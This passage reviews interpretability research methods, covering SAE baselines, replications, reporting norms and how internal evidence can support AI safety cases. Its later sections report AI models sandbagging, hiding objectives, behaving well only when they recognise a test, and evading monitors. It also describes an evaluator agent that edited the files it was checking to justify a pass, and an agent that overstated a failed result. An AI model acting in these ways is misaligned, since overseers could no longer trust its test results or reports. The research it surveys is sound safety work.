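That baseline is available only to people who have the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested AI agents on a similar task with tools that turn activations into text. Agents with these tools outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the training data. Natural language autoencoders are not SAEs, and many claims in their descriptions are unsupported. Unsupported claims are less of a problem for an investigator, who can check a false lead and drop it, than for a detector that has to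 classify every prompt correctly.

In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses, but said that for known concepts they do worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes". (A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour.) It remains unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than simpler methods that need no access to the model's internals, a doubt that one of the DeepMind researchers raised in the discussion with Marks.

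### How to state a partial result

Many results in interpretability are partial, so readers need to know which part the researchers have explained. That means knowing at least how much of the model's performance the explanation recovers, what baseline the researchers used to measure that recovery, and on what share of prompts the explanation works.

The percentage of loss that an SAE recovers can vary greatly with the choice of baseline. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.3 when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. If the baseline is zeroing that layer, which raises the loss to 12, the SAE recovers (12 − 3.3) ÷ (12 − 3), or 97 percent. The same SAE recovers 90 percent if the baseline is a crude model of word frequencies with a loss of 6, and 50 percent if it is a much smaller language model with a loss of 3.6.

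Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, thought this misled people outside the field. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. In a reply, Leo Gao agreed that zero ablation gives misleadingly large numbers. Nanda also agreed, but warned that converting to computation is hard because researchers seldom have the right scaling curve. He usually reports the plain change in loss, which at least does not depend on a baseline.

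The share of components that are interpretable can be just as misleading. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE in which a small group of uninterpretable latents reconstructs the activations perfectly, while every other latent detects a particular pair of words. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so in an SAE with 131,072 latents, the uninterpretable group could be under 3 percent of the total. An average over latents would make this SAE look about 97 percent interpretable, even though the uninterpretable latents carry all the information. The team therefore recommends also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active.

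*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an unusually direct figure for how often its method worked. Anthropic researchers built attribution graphs, which trace how features in a simplified copy of a model influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful case studies captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Without the success rate, readers of the case studies could easily have assumed that the method usually works.

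The figure has limits because the researchers both chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying. A stricter version would fix the prompts and the standard of success in advance, and report how often a simpler method met that standard. It also helps to separate the share of prompts an explanation covers from the share of performance it recovers on them. An explanation that recovers 80 percent of the performance on a quarter of prompts and nothing on the rest has the same average, 20 percent, as one that recovers 20 percent on every prompt. The first could be very useful to someone who can tell which prompts it covers.

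The value of a partial explanation depends on its purpose, and researchers argued about this at length in 2023. That August, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the proposed ways interpretability might make AI safer and found nearly all of them weak. Among other things, he thought using it to check a model for deception was far out of reach. Incomplete explanations are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to list everything a model might do, because they could leave out the dangerous part.

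An incomplete or imprecise explanation is less of a problem for someone investigating one strange answer. Marks has long doubted that exhaustive, precise explanations are much more valuable than vague ones, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful. Google DeepMind similarly says that interpretability is good at providing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, and now looks for uses that don't require high confidence in an explanation.

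### Lab-meeting notes and other outlets

DeepMind published its SAE results as a set of "snippets" that the team did not think suitable for a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes such work in a regular series called *Circuits Updates*. In the October issue, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The team writes in that issue's introduction that some items are early versions of work it expects to publish and that others are minor points it will probably never write up. It asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team makes the same request in the June issue, in which Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) present a new kind of SAE.

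This format makes failures easier to report, and other people can learn of them months earlier. In a comment on the DeepMind post, a researcher said his group had found in 2023 that linear probes classified well but their directions were no use for steering a model, while the simple difference between the average activations of two classes worked well for both. The group reported these results only as one figure in a much longer paper. He now thinks that interpretability researchers have long underrated baselines, and that a separate paper might have helped.

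The disadvantage of informal posts is that nobody has to check them before they appear. DeepMind's post still contains a "TODO" in place of a cross-reference, and a reader found a mislabelled figure. These errors are harmless, but similar ones in the data or code would be harder to see. The lab-meeting request applies to successes as much as to failures, and people who later cite a result may leave the request out. Teams also still choose which results to post. The October update, for example, describes only one new method, which worked better than its predecessors.

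Two reviewed workshop series that began in 2020, the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP and "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invite papers about reasonable ideas that failed. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, so a careful paper about a failed idea can be accepted. LessWrong's moderators featured the DeepMind post partly because it reported negative results and explained how they had changed the team's plans.

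### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and measure progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task can be tested on today's models and stands in for what researchers want to do with future ones.

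SAEs were an important example in the team's argument for changing its approach. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to get better reconstruction from fewer active latents, and concluded that it had learned little about whether they were useful until it tried them on tasks. It also gives other reasons for the change. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested. Most existing methods struggled with long reasoning and with models that act over many steps. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, partly because it thinks AGI could arrive in two to five. It now thinks the best argument for the new approach is that the approach seems to have an impact.

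The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and one about ordinary use, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple method. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to verify that such an intervention has removed the model's awareness of the test and has not changed its behaviour in some other way.

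A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. In the commenter's view, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The DeepMind team does leave some room for curiosity, suggesting that researchers explore for a limited time, ideally two weeks, and then find a task that tests the findings. It also calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not ask everyone to stop pursuing it. But two weeks is very short for basic science, so the objection still partly holds.

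Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey gives two main reasons, both of which make tools that inspect activations more urgent. First, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Second, a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to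 monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better, though the team does not yet trust such tools as a main line of defence.

Negative results influenced both the DeepMind and Anthropic teams, but neither changed direction because of them alone. They seem to have mattered more at DeepMind, where failed tasks persuaded the team that its old measures of progress were poor. Anthropic puts more emphasis on the demand for investigations and monitoring. Both teams also had new models to study, which were more capable and more worrying than those of 2023.

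Some researchers have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the trouble with SAEs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original neurons are the right parts to study. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had helped persuade the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts because of superposition. Cammarata attributes the mixing to defects in InceptionV1's architecture, made worse by weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He calls his explanation a working hypothesis. The 99 to 100 percent figure needs a comparison with random directions, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in random directions as often as in BERT's neurons.

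Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons against baselines on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. But they were usually worse detectors than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as SAE latents had been.

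## Replication, review and reporting standards

Few teams have repeated another team's interpretability results, whether positive or negative. Repeating a study can mean running the original code again, writing new code from the paper's description, or testing the same claim on a different model. Researchers don't use consistent terms for these. Lan and colleagues use "replication" for an exact repeat and "reproduction" for a repeat under varied conditions, while many other researchers reverse the two definitions.

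Rerunning a study's code shows that the files are complete and that they produced the published numbers, but it also repeats any mistake in the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from an AI agent's study of how a model completes acronyms. The agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit on a correlation measure, but didn't mention that its code used only the first 20 examples. Another agent repeated the experiment from the written instructions, used the whole dataset and got 0.72. Rerunning the original code would have given 0.66 again, without revealing that the score came from only part of the dataset.

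Replicating an experiment with new code takes much longer than rerunning the original code, but it forces researchers to look at every choice the original team made. Miller and colleagues rewrote several published circuit experiments and then showed how much the scores depended on the kind of ablation.

Testing a claim on a different model shows how general it is. A failure on the new model is harder to interpret, because the claim may still be true of the original. Anthropic used Llama, an open model, to rebuild the model from its auditing game so that outsiders could study it. The researchers found an SAE latent related to reinforcement learning that was active when the rebuilt model pursued its hidden goal. But they did not run the game again, so they don't know whether the latent would have helped auditors find that goal.

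### Coffee and coffins

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that SAEs could find interpretable features in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that these features could be used to steer it. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents. Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. For each of the model's 32 layers, they used public SAEs with 32,768 latents, which a language model had labelled.

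The basic results replicated. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four sets of sentences, from those about subjects like quantum physics to those about cappuccino. Given the words "My favorite drink is", the model normally continued with a margarita, but steering with this latent made it write about coffee. Steering in the opposite direction removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. More abstract latents worked too, including one for regret and mourning and one for phrases like "would have".

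Other latents behaved in ways that their labels did not predict.

| Label (shortened) | What happened |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | Responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also responded to exposure in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Did not respond to "coffee" alone, but did respond to "cup of poison" |
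| Climate change and its impacts | Was active on 97 percent of all tokens |
| Tennis | Weak steering changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. Stronger steering changed it to tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | Steering changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin |

Layer 18 alone had five latents with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and checked which of the five latents responded most to each list. It was the latent with the matching label for only two of the five lists, while random matching would average one. Someone choosing a latent to steer with could not rely on these labels.

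Some of the failures are more serious than others. A latent that consistently detects "coff" may just have the wrong label, since its effect on the output matched what activated it. The steering failures are weaker evidence. Each is a single 70-token completion, sampled with some randomness under one fixed seed. A small intervention can change much of the text in such a sample, so the switch from baseball to soccer may have nothing to do with tennis. Several completions at each steering strength would have shown whether the pattern was real.

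The paper also seems to describe steering in two ways. In the main text, the coefficient multiplies the latent's existing output, so steering would do nothing when the latent is inactive. In the appendix, it multiplies the latent's direction. Anyone repeating the replication would need to find out which description is right.

Ronge and colleagues criticise earlier work for presenting its best examples without reporting how many latents are hard to interpret. They acknowledge that their own examples are selected too, but argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use SAEs where safety depends on them. That is a fair objection to a claim of reliability, but measuring how common the failures are would take a random sample. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen latents had misleading labels, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate across the whole SAE would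 run from about 13 to 29 percent. That estimate would apply only to these SAEs, which are much smaller than Anthropic's largest one.

### Second Look Research

Replications have been rare mainly because they take a lot of work and bring little credit. Lan and colleagues point out that researchers under deadline pressure gain little prestige from checking small parts of other people's papers. The work is also unpredictable, because the original code may be incomplete or missing.

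Second Look Research, an organisation devoted to replicating AI safety studies, ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* advertised the fellowship and said Second Look was also seeking a full-time cofounder. A planning post, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, lists five criteria for choosing papers: how much a paper influences discussion and policy, how much other research depends on it, how likely it seems to fail replication, how much the replication would cost, and how recent the paper is.

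These are sensible criteria for a small team, but they make the results hard to generalise. If the team picks papers that look weak, a larger share will probably fail than in the field as a whole. Estimating the field's failure rate would require choosing papers at random.

The fellows found code that was incomplete or used different settings from those in the paper. They also found that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring models' written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, which was much more capable than the models Google had tested. Second Look then planned to rerun its replicated experiments whenever a company released a new frontier model, at a cost of up to about $5,000 per paper. It would start with one part-time undergraduate.

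A new model may have been trained on the original paper and may recognise the test, which makes replication harder. The lack of open weights is a bigger obstacle for interpretability, because outsiders can repeat behavioural experiments on a closed frontier model but need its weights to repeat experiments on its circuits.

### Agents that check the code

AI agents could make replication much cheaper. Bai and colleagues built an evaluator called MechEvalAgent on top of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It receives a project's plan and report together with its code and data, and divides the checking among several agents:

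- Agents that check coherence ask whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions.
- Agents that check reproducibility run the code. One of them then repeats the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the report, and another compares the two sets of results, which must agree within 5 percent.
- An agent that checks generalisability tries the finding on a new model and on new data. It gets up to three attempts, and one working example is enough to pass.

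The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. In ten, an agent had tried to replicate published work, and in another ten, an agent had studied an open question, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The other ten were repositories from human researchers. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and a checklist item counted as failed if it failed in any run.

More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check. These figures exaggerate how many findings are wrong. A redundant block of code could make a project fail on reproducibility, and the human and automated evaluators agreed about redundancy only 30 to 40 percent of the time. Many of the errors in agents' code were early mistakes that the agents later fixed. The rule for combining runs is also strict, because one failed judgement in any run fails the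 project. The reproducibility checklist has up to 11 items, so three runs produce up to 33 judgements. If the evaluator had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly failing each item, about half of all flawless projects would fail.

All 20 of the agents' projects lacked an adequate measure of statistical uncertainty, as did four of the ten human projects. The repository for a 2024 method of removing concepts from language models was missing the code for two of the paper's analyses, so nobody could rerun them.

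In the most striking case, an agent had to find the circuit for the IOI task in a new experiment. The circuit it proposed kept −4.2 percent of the model's logit difference, compared with 87 percent in the original study. The negative score means that the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit on average. The agent nevertheless wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published conclusion from its training data. The human evaluator could have caught the contradiction without running any code, because the score was in the agent's own records, but noted only that the justification was insufficient.

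Three authors checked the same projects by hand, one person per project, and took 2.2 hours on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one. It found 67 of the 87 failures the humans found, and another 51 they had not. Its judgements agreed with theirs more than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent for versions that could not run the code.

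Some of the 51 extra failures may not be real errors. A few came from different readings of the checklist. Agreement with the humans also rose to 89 percent when an item counted as failed only if at least two of the three runs failed it. The humans rated the evaluator's reasoning above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped to develop the evaluator. The evaluator also missed 20 failures, including a serious one in which an agent reported a neuron's score as if it applied to a whole set of tasks, when it came from a single translation task.

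Automated evaluators also need supervision. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking in order to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to avoid giving negative feedback. The team restricted the agent's file access and tracked every change, which is safer than relying on instructions.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) go further and have agents propose hypotheses, run the experiments and check the results. To measure how reliably their system runs experiments, they had it reproduce 16 published papers, and human experts and a language model judged the outcomes independently. The system did better than Claude Code and an earlier AI-scientist system, but this comparison between agents doesn't show how many of the 16 papers were right. An agent may also already know a published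 result, as the IOI case suggests, which would make a matching result weaker evidence.

Such systems will also produce many more claims that need checking. Mechanist has already reported finding attention heads in the Pythia models that track what other people believe. When one of its findings fails verification, it revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until the finding passes or the budget runs out. A false finding may eventually pass by chance, as it may when a researcher tries many analyses, so readers need to know how many attempts came before each success.

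### An audit of causal claims

Rerunning an experiment can't show that its result justifies the conclusion. Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing to see whether authors state the assumptions that connect their results to their conclusions. One person coded all ten from the full text. Two others then independently coded 30 papers, but they saw only each paper's title, abstract, topic, venue and year.

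The table shows the results for the ten papers and how well the two coders agreed on the 30, before and after correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa.

| Question | Ten papers | Raw agreement on the 30 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract give a basis for its causal claim? | None do. Two make an explicit claim without one, and eight only imply a claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | None have a dedicated section. Six discuss them in part | 57% | 0.26 |
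| Does it test whether the claim could be false? | None do fully. Three do in part | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it use a score, such as faithfulness, in place of stated assumptions? | Five do, three do in part, and two do not | 77% | 0.43 |

Both papers that separated scores from assumptions examined a method's failures. One was Makelov and colleagues' study of patching a single direction.

None of the 30 papers received credit for a dedicated section on assumptions either, but this adds almost no evidence because the coders did not see the main text. Lin and Liu say they were auditing the part of a paper that readers see first, which is reasonable, but it limits the result to abstracts, and few abstracts in any field would mention such a section. The evidence about whole papers comes from the ten.

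Lin and Liu chose those ten deliberately and say the results are not an estimate for the whole field. Even if they had chosen at random, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with up to a quarter of all papers having one. The number of papers that used a score in place of assumptions is also uncertain, ranging from 19 of the 30 when the stricter coder decided disagreements to 26 when the more lenient one did. A later recoding agreed poorly with the first, with a kappa of 0.25 on this question and 0.08 on whether assumptions were stated. Lin and Liu take the disagreement over assumptions as a sign that papers state them unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

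The IOI study shows how much the coding depends on those rules. The coder recorded no test that could have proved the study's claim false, but Wang and colleagues' greedy search for missing mechanisms looks very much like one, and they reported that the circuit failed it. The broader finding is still believable, because the study never listed its assumptions in one place, so readers have to work out which ones the test addressed.

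### Three proposed norms

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what it is based on. In the main text, authors would number their assumptions, give the evidence for each, and describe a test or possible finding that would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions change if an assumption fails. Economists already work this way when they make causal claims.

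*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a reporting workflow that combines its advice on null models and tied explanations. Researchers following it would also state the questions, candidate explanations and error measure they used, and report the uncertainty of the result.

Lan and colleagues focus on what happens after publication. They propose a public platform where anyone can post replications, failed attempts and even criticisms of a single plot, and where researchers can debate and revise guidelines at any time. Much of this material already exists but is hard to find. For example, someone tested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but reported this in a comment on a blog post. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would mark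 the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims.

| Norm | What it asks of an author | Error it is best at catching | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of assumptions (Lin and Liu) | List and defend the steps from result to causal claim | A sound measurement that does not support the conclusion | A bug, or a result due to chance |
| Statistical reporting (*Dead Salmons*) | Run null models, and report uncertainty and ties | A score that a random network or another explanation could match | A poor choice of null model, or code that differs from the paper |
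| Continuous public review (Lan and colleagues) | Share code and evidence, and respond to later findings | A mistake that someone discovers after publication | Anything that nobody chooses to check |

The norms overlap in practice, and any of them could have helped with the misleading MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues studied. An author who had to write "patching does not activate a dormant pathway" might have thought to patch the whole MLP. A null model with random MLP weights would also have cast doubt on the direction. Public review would have linked Makelov and colleagues' criticism to every earlier claim that relied on the method.

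Lan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical audit that shows why replication alone is not enough. Researchers claim to have found the components a model uses to flag possible heart attacks. Auditors rerun part of the study with new seeds and prompts and get similar results, but then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". Suppose patching a component changes the probabilities of "urgent", "not urgent" and all other words from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but the model is no closer to choosing it over "not urgent", so the researchers' conclusion is wrong even though their result replicates.

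### Cost, checklists and timing

All three norms take time that researchers could spend on new work. The time needed for *Dead Salmons*' workflow depends mainly on the null model, and is longest when researchers have to retrain SAEs. Lan and colleagues propose rewarding checking through a platform with public profiles that show each person's reviews, replications and corrections, which they compare to how programmers use GitHub. They also expect agents to do some of the routine checking. Their proposal is untested because the platform doesn't yet have a community of users, and public profiles will help only if employers and universities value them.

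A more worrying objection is that authors will fill in the required sections without thinking. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from empty ones. But they also supply templates that authors can copy, which could easily encourage the boilerplate they want to avoid. Lin and Liu's rule applies only to causal claims, so authors could escape it by removing causal language. This might be an improvement if the evidence was never causal, but not if readers still took the claim as causal.

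Lan and colleagues say that guidelines should be minimal and that meeting them should never count as proof of quality. Bai and colleagues saw the limits of such checks in their own evaluator, whose checklist forced a clear yes or no even when the evidence was mixed.

Some researchers think it is too early for standards because methods change quickly. Lan and colleagues reply that early attempts at standards will reveal where people disagree, and that techniques such as patching and steering are likely to last. Lin and Liu add that they require only the assumptions an experiment already depends on, not any particular theory of causation.

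If the field had adopted detailed rules for judging sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024, those rules would have needed major changes once researchers tested SAEs on practical tasks. But a general rule to compare SAEs with simple baselines and random controls would have been useful from the start. Standards this general seem safe to adopt now, while rules about particular metrics or thresholds should probably stay easy to change.

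## What interpretability evidence can support in a safety case

A mistaken claim about a model much more capable than GPT-2 small could lead a company to release that model when it shouldn't, as well as wasting other researchers' time. Some developers and governments now want the reasoning behind release decisions set out in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of using a system in a particular setting are acceptable. The developer writes it before a major decision, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Buhl, Sett and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise.

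### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the four parts with a sketch of a safety case for a widely available AI model. They don't claim that a case like this would be good enough for actual use.

| Part | What it provides | Example from the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The main claim, which must be about outcomes | The chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 10⁻⁷ a year |
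| Argument | Smaller claims that together imply the objective | The model can't cause such harm even if it tries, because its abilities fall short of several red lines |
| Evidence | Results, and how the developer obtained them | Capability tests, and reports from outside experts who tried to get harmful behaviour from the model |
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone can use the model online, and the developer must write a new case if its abilities improve by more than a stated buffer |

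The argument in this sketch stops working once a model can cause a catastrophe. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will work or that the model won't use its abilities harmfully. Behavioural tests alone are weak support for the second argument, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

Interpretability researchers could support a safety case by showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, by detecting misbehaviour as it happens, or by checking whether a behavioural test means what it seems to mean. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence as one type among several. Researchers disagree about how much any of this evidence should count. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early account of applying safety cases to advanced AI, acknowledges disagreement about the strength of the arguments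 it describes. Critics in other industries say that safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review.

### Showing that a mechanism is absent

In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three possible safety cases for models that might be able to sabotage the company's work, and wrote that none "fully succeeds" (*Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*). One of them relied on mechanistic interpretability. In that sketch, researchers use dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to find "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. The company then monitors these features, and if they activate more than a handful of times after release, it withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

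*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how anyone would find features of high concern. Dictionary learning generally finds only features that occur in its data, and features of high concern should almost never occur in ordinary use. Researchers could look for them in the model before safety training, in transcripts of harmful behaviour from another source, or in a model steered into behaving badly. But they would then have to assume that the same features activate when the released model misbehaves on its own.

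Milder features are easier to find. Researchers could learn a deception feature from harmless role-play, such as a model lying as a shady car salesman, and then test whether it also activates when the model falsely says that code is safe. A reply from the sketch's side agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem. It suggested a useful rule might need to combine features, for instance by requiring signs of harmful intent and no sign that the model is writing a fictional character's thoughts.

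Even a very accurate explanation can leave out the part that matters. If a mechanism changes the model's output on one prompt in a million, an explanation that omits it can still match the model on 99.9999 percent of prompts. Nanda (2025) writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that it is incredibly hard to prove that a model has no deception circuit, because researchers might have missed it.

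A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. This would require a strict definition of "understood". Another commenter replied that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that nobody has interpreted, for example in the exact sizes of its coefficients. Current explanations are also far from 99.9 percent. A third commenter thought that none accounted for more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny part of a model that it addressed.

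A claim that a problem is absent depends mostly on how good the search for it was. In its plans for safety cases, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that finding nothing is good evidence of safety only if there are positive reasons to think the search was reliable, such as a capable team with a strong incentive to find problems. The most direct way to test a search is to plant problems and count how many the searchers miss.

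### What thirty planted problems can show

Suppose a method finds all 30 problems that someone has planted. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of missing none of n independent problems is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of m that makes this probability 0.05:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30, the bound is 9.5 percent, so a perfect score on 30 problems is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly one in ten. A single miss would raise the bound to 14.9 percent.

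| Planted problems, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These bounds are far from the objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of containing a mechanism that would certainly cause a disaster within a year. If the method has a 9.5 percent miss rate and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1 percent. The reduction is useful, but 0.1 percent is still 10,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁷. Reaching the limit with this method alone would require detecting about 300,000 planted problems without a miss, so the rest of the safety case would have to provide most of the reduction in risk.

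The calculation also assumes that real problems resemble the planted ones. If one team makes all 30 with the same training recipe, the searchers may be detecting traces of that recipe, and the test provides little evidence about other recipes. If 10 percent of real problems are of a kind nobody planted, and the method misses all of those, the upper bound on the overall miss rate rises from 9.5 to about 18.6 percent (0.9 × 9.5 + 10). The planted test would not reveal this increase.

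Goldowsky-Dill thinks it is feasible to plant problems that imitate poisoned training data, where a model behaves badly in response to a trigger. Realistic models that scheme against their developers would be much harder to make. He notes that a developer could instead study the first model it caught scheming, but calls this "a risky game". The people searching for problems also have to be given clean models without being told they are clean, because a method that reports a problem in every model would also find every planted one.

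### Blind auditing games

The fairest tests so far are auditing games, in which one group hides something in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, such as a supposed preference for chocolate even in recipes it doesn't suit. The model also exploited errors it had been taught about but not trained to exploit.

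Four teams had three days to investigate a model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three discovered that it was optimizing for high scores from reward models. They used SAEs, searches of the training data, and misleading inputs meant to expose this objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not discover the objective.

This difference is only weak evidence that looking inside the model helped. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. That team also lacked the training data, so the game could not separate the effect of looking inside the model from the effect of having the data. Marks's later finding that searching the training data worked well suggests that much of the advantage may have come from the data. Three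 successes also give only a weak bound, as the table shows, and all three were on the same model.

Some methods that use only the model's text also worked well when the researchers tried them after the game. In one, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* warned that this might be harder with a commercial model. Companies put much more effort into training their products to sound friendly than researchers put into a test model, so a product might be better at saying nice things about itself.

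*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reported less encouraging results. Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and a blue team could not reliably identify them. The red team defeated methods based on the models' text by training sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Methods that used activations looked more promising at first, but the red team's training could defeat them too.

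Further training worked better. After training on a single correct demonstration, the sandbagging models consistently performed at their full ability. But honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The method may still be useful to a developer who only wants to measure a model's true ability and doesn't need to know whether it was hiding anything.

More recent tests use AI agents as the auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents natural language autoencoders, and the agents could succeed without the model's training data. This removes one of the main doubts about the 2025 game. Using agents also makes larger tests practical, because nobody has to recruit a new team for each planted problem. None of these games yet has close to the hundreds of varied problems that a 1 percent bound would require.

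### How developers use internal evidence now

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic promises assessments of Claude's behaviour that include interpretability findings. It also promises to test its methods on intentionally misaligned models and to publish the results in risk reports or system cards, which are documents where developers describe a model and its safety tests.

The clearest published examples use interpretability to check behavioural tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They found some and checked them with other methods, such as changing the prompts. Such checks are essential because natural language autoencoders produce many unsupported claims.

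A finding like this makes a good test result less reassuring, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. In an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic went further and suppressed the model's apparent awareness of being tested, after which it misbehaved more often. Unchanged behaviour would have supported the original result only weakly, because the intervention might have failed to remove the awareness. Internal evidence seems more useful for exposing a misleading test than for confirming a good one.

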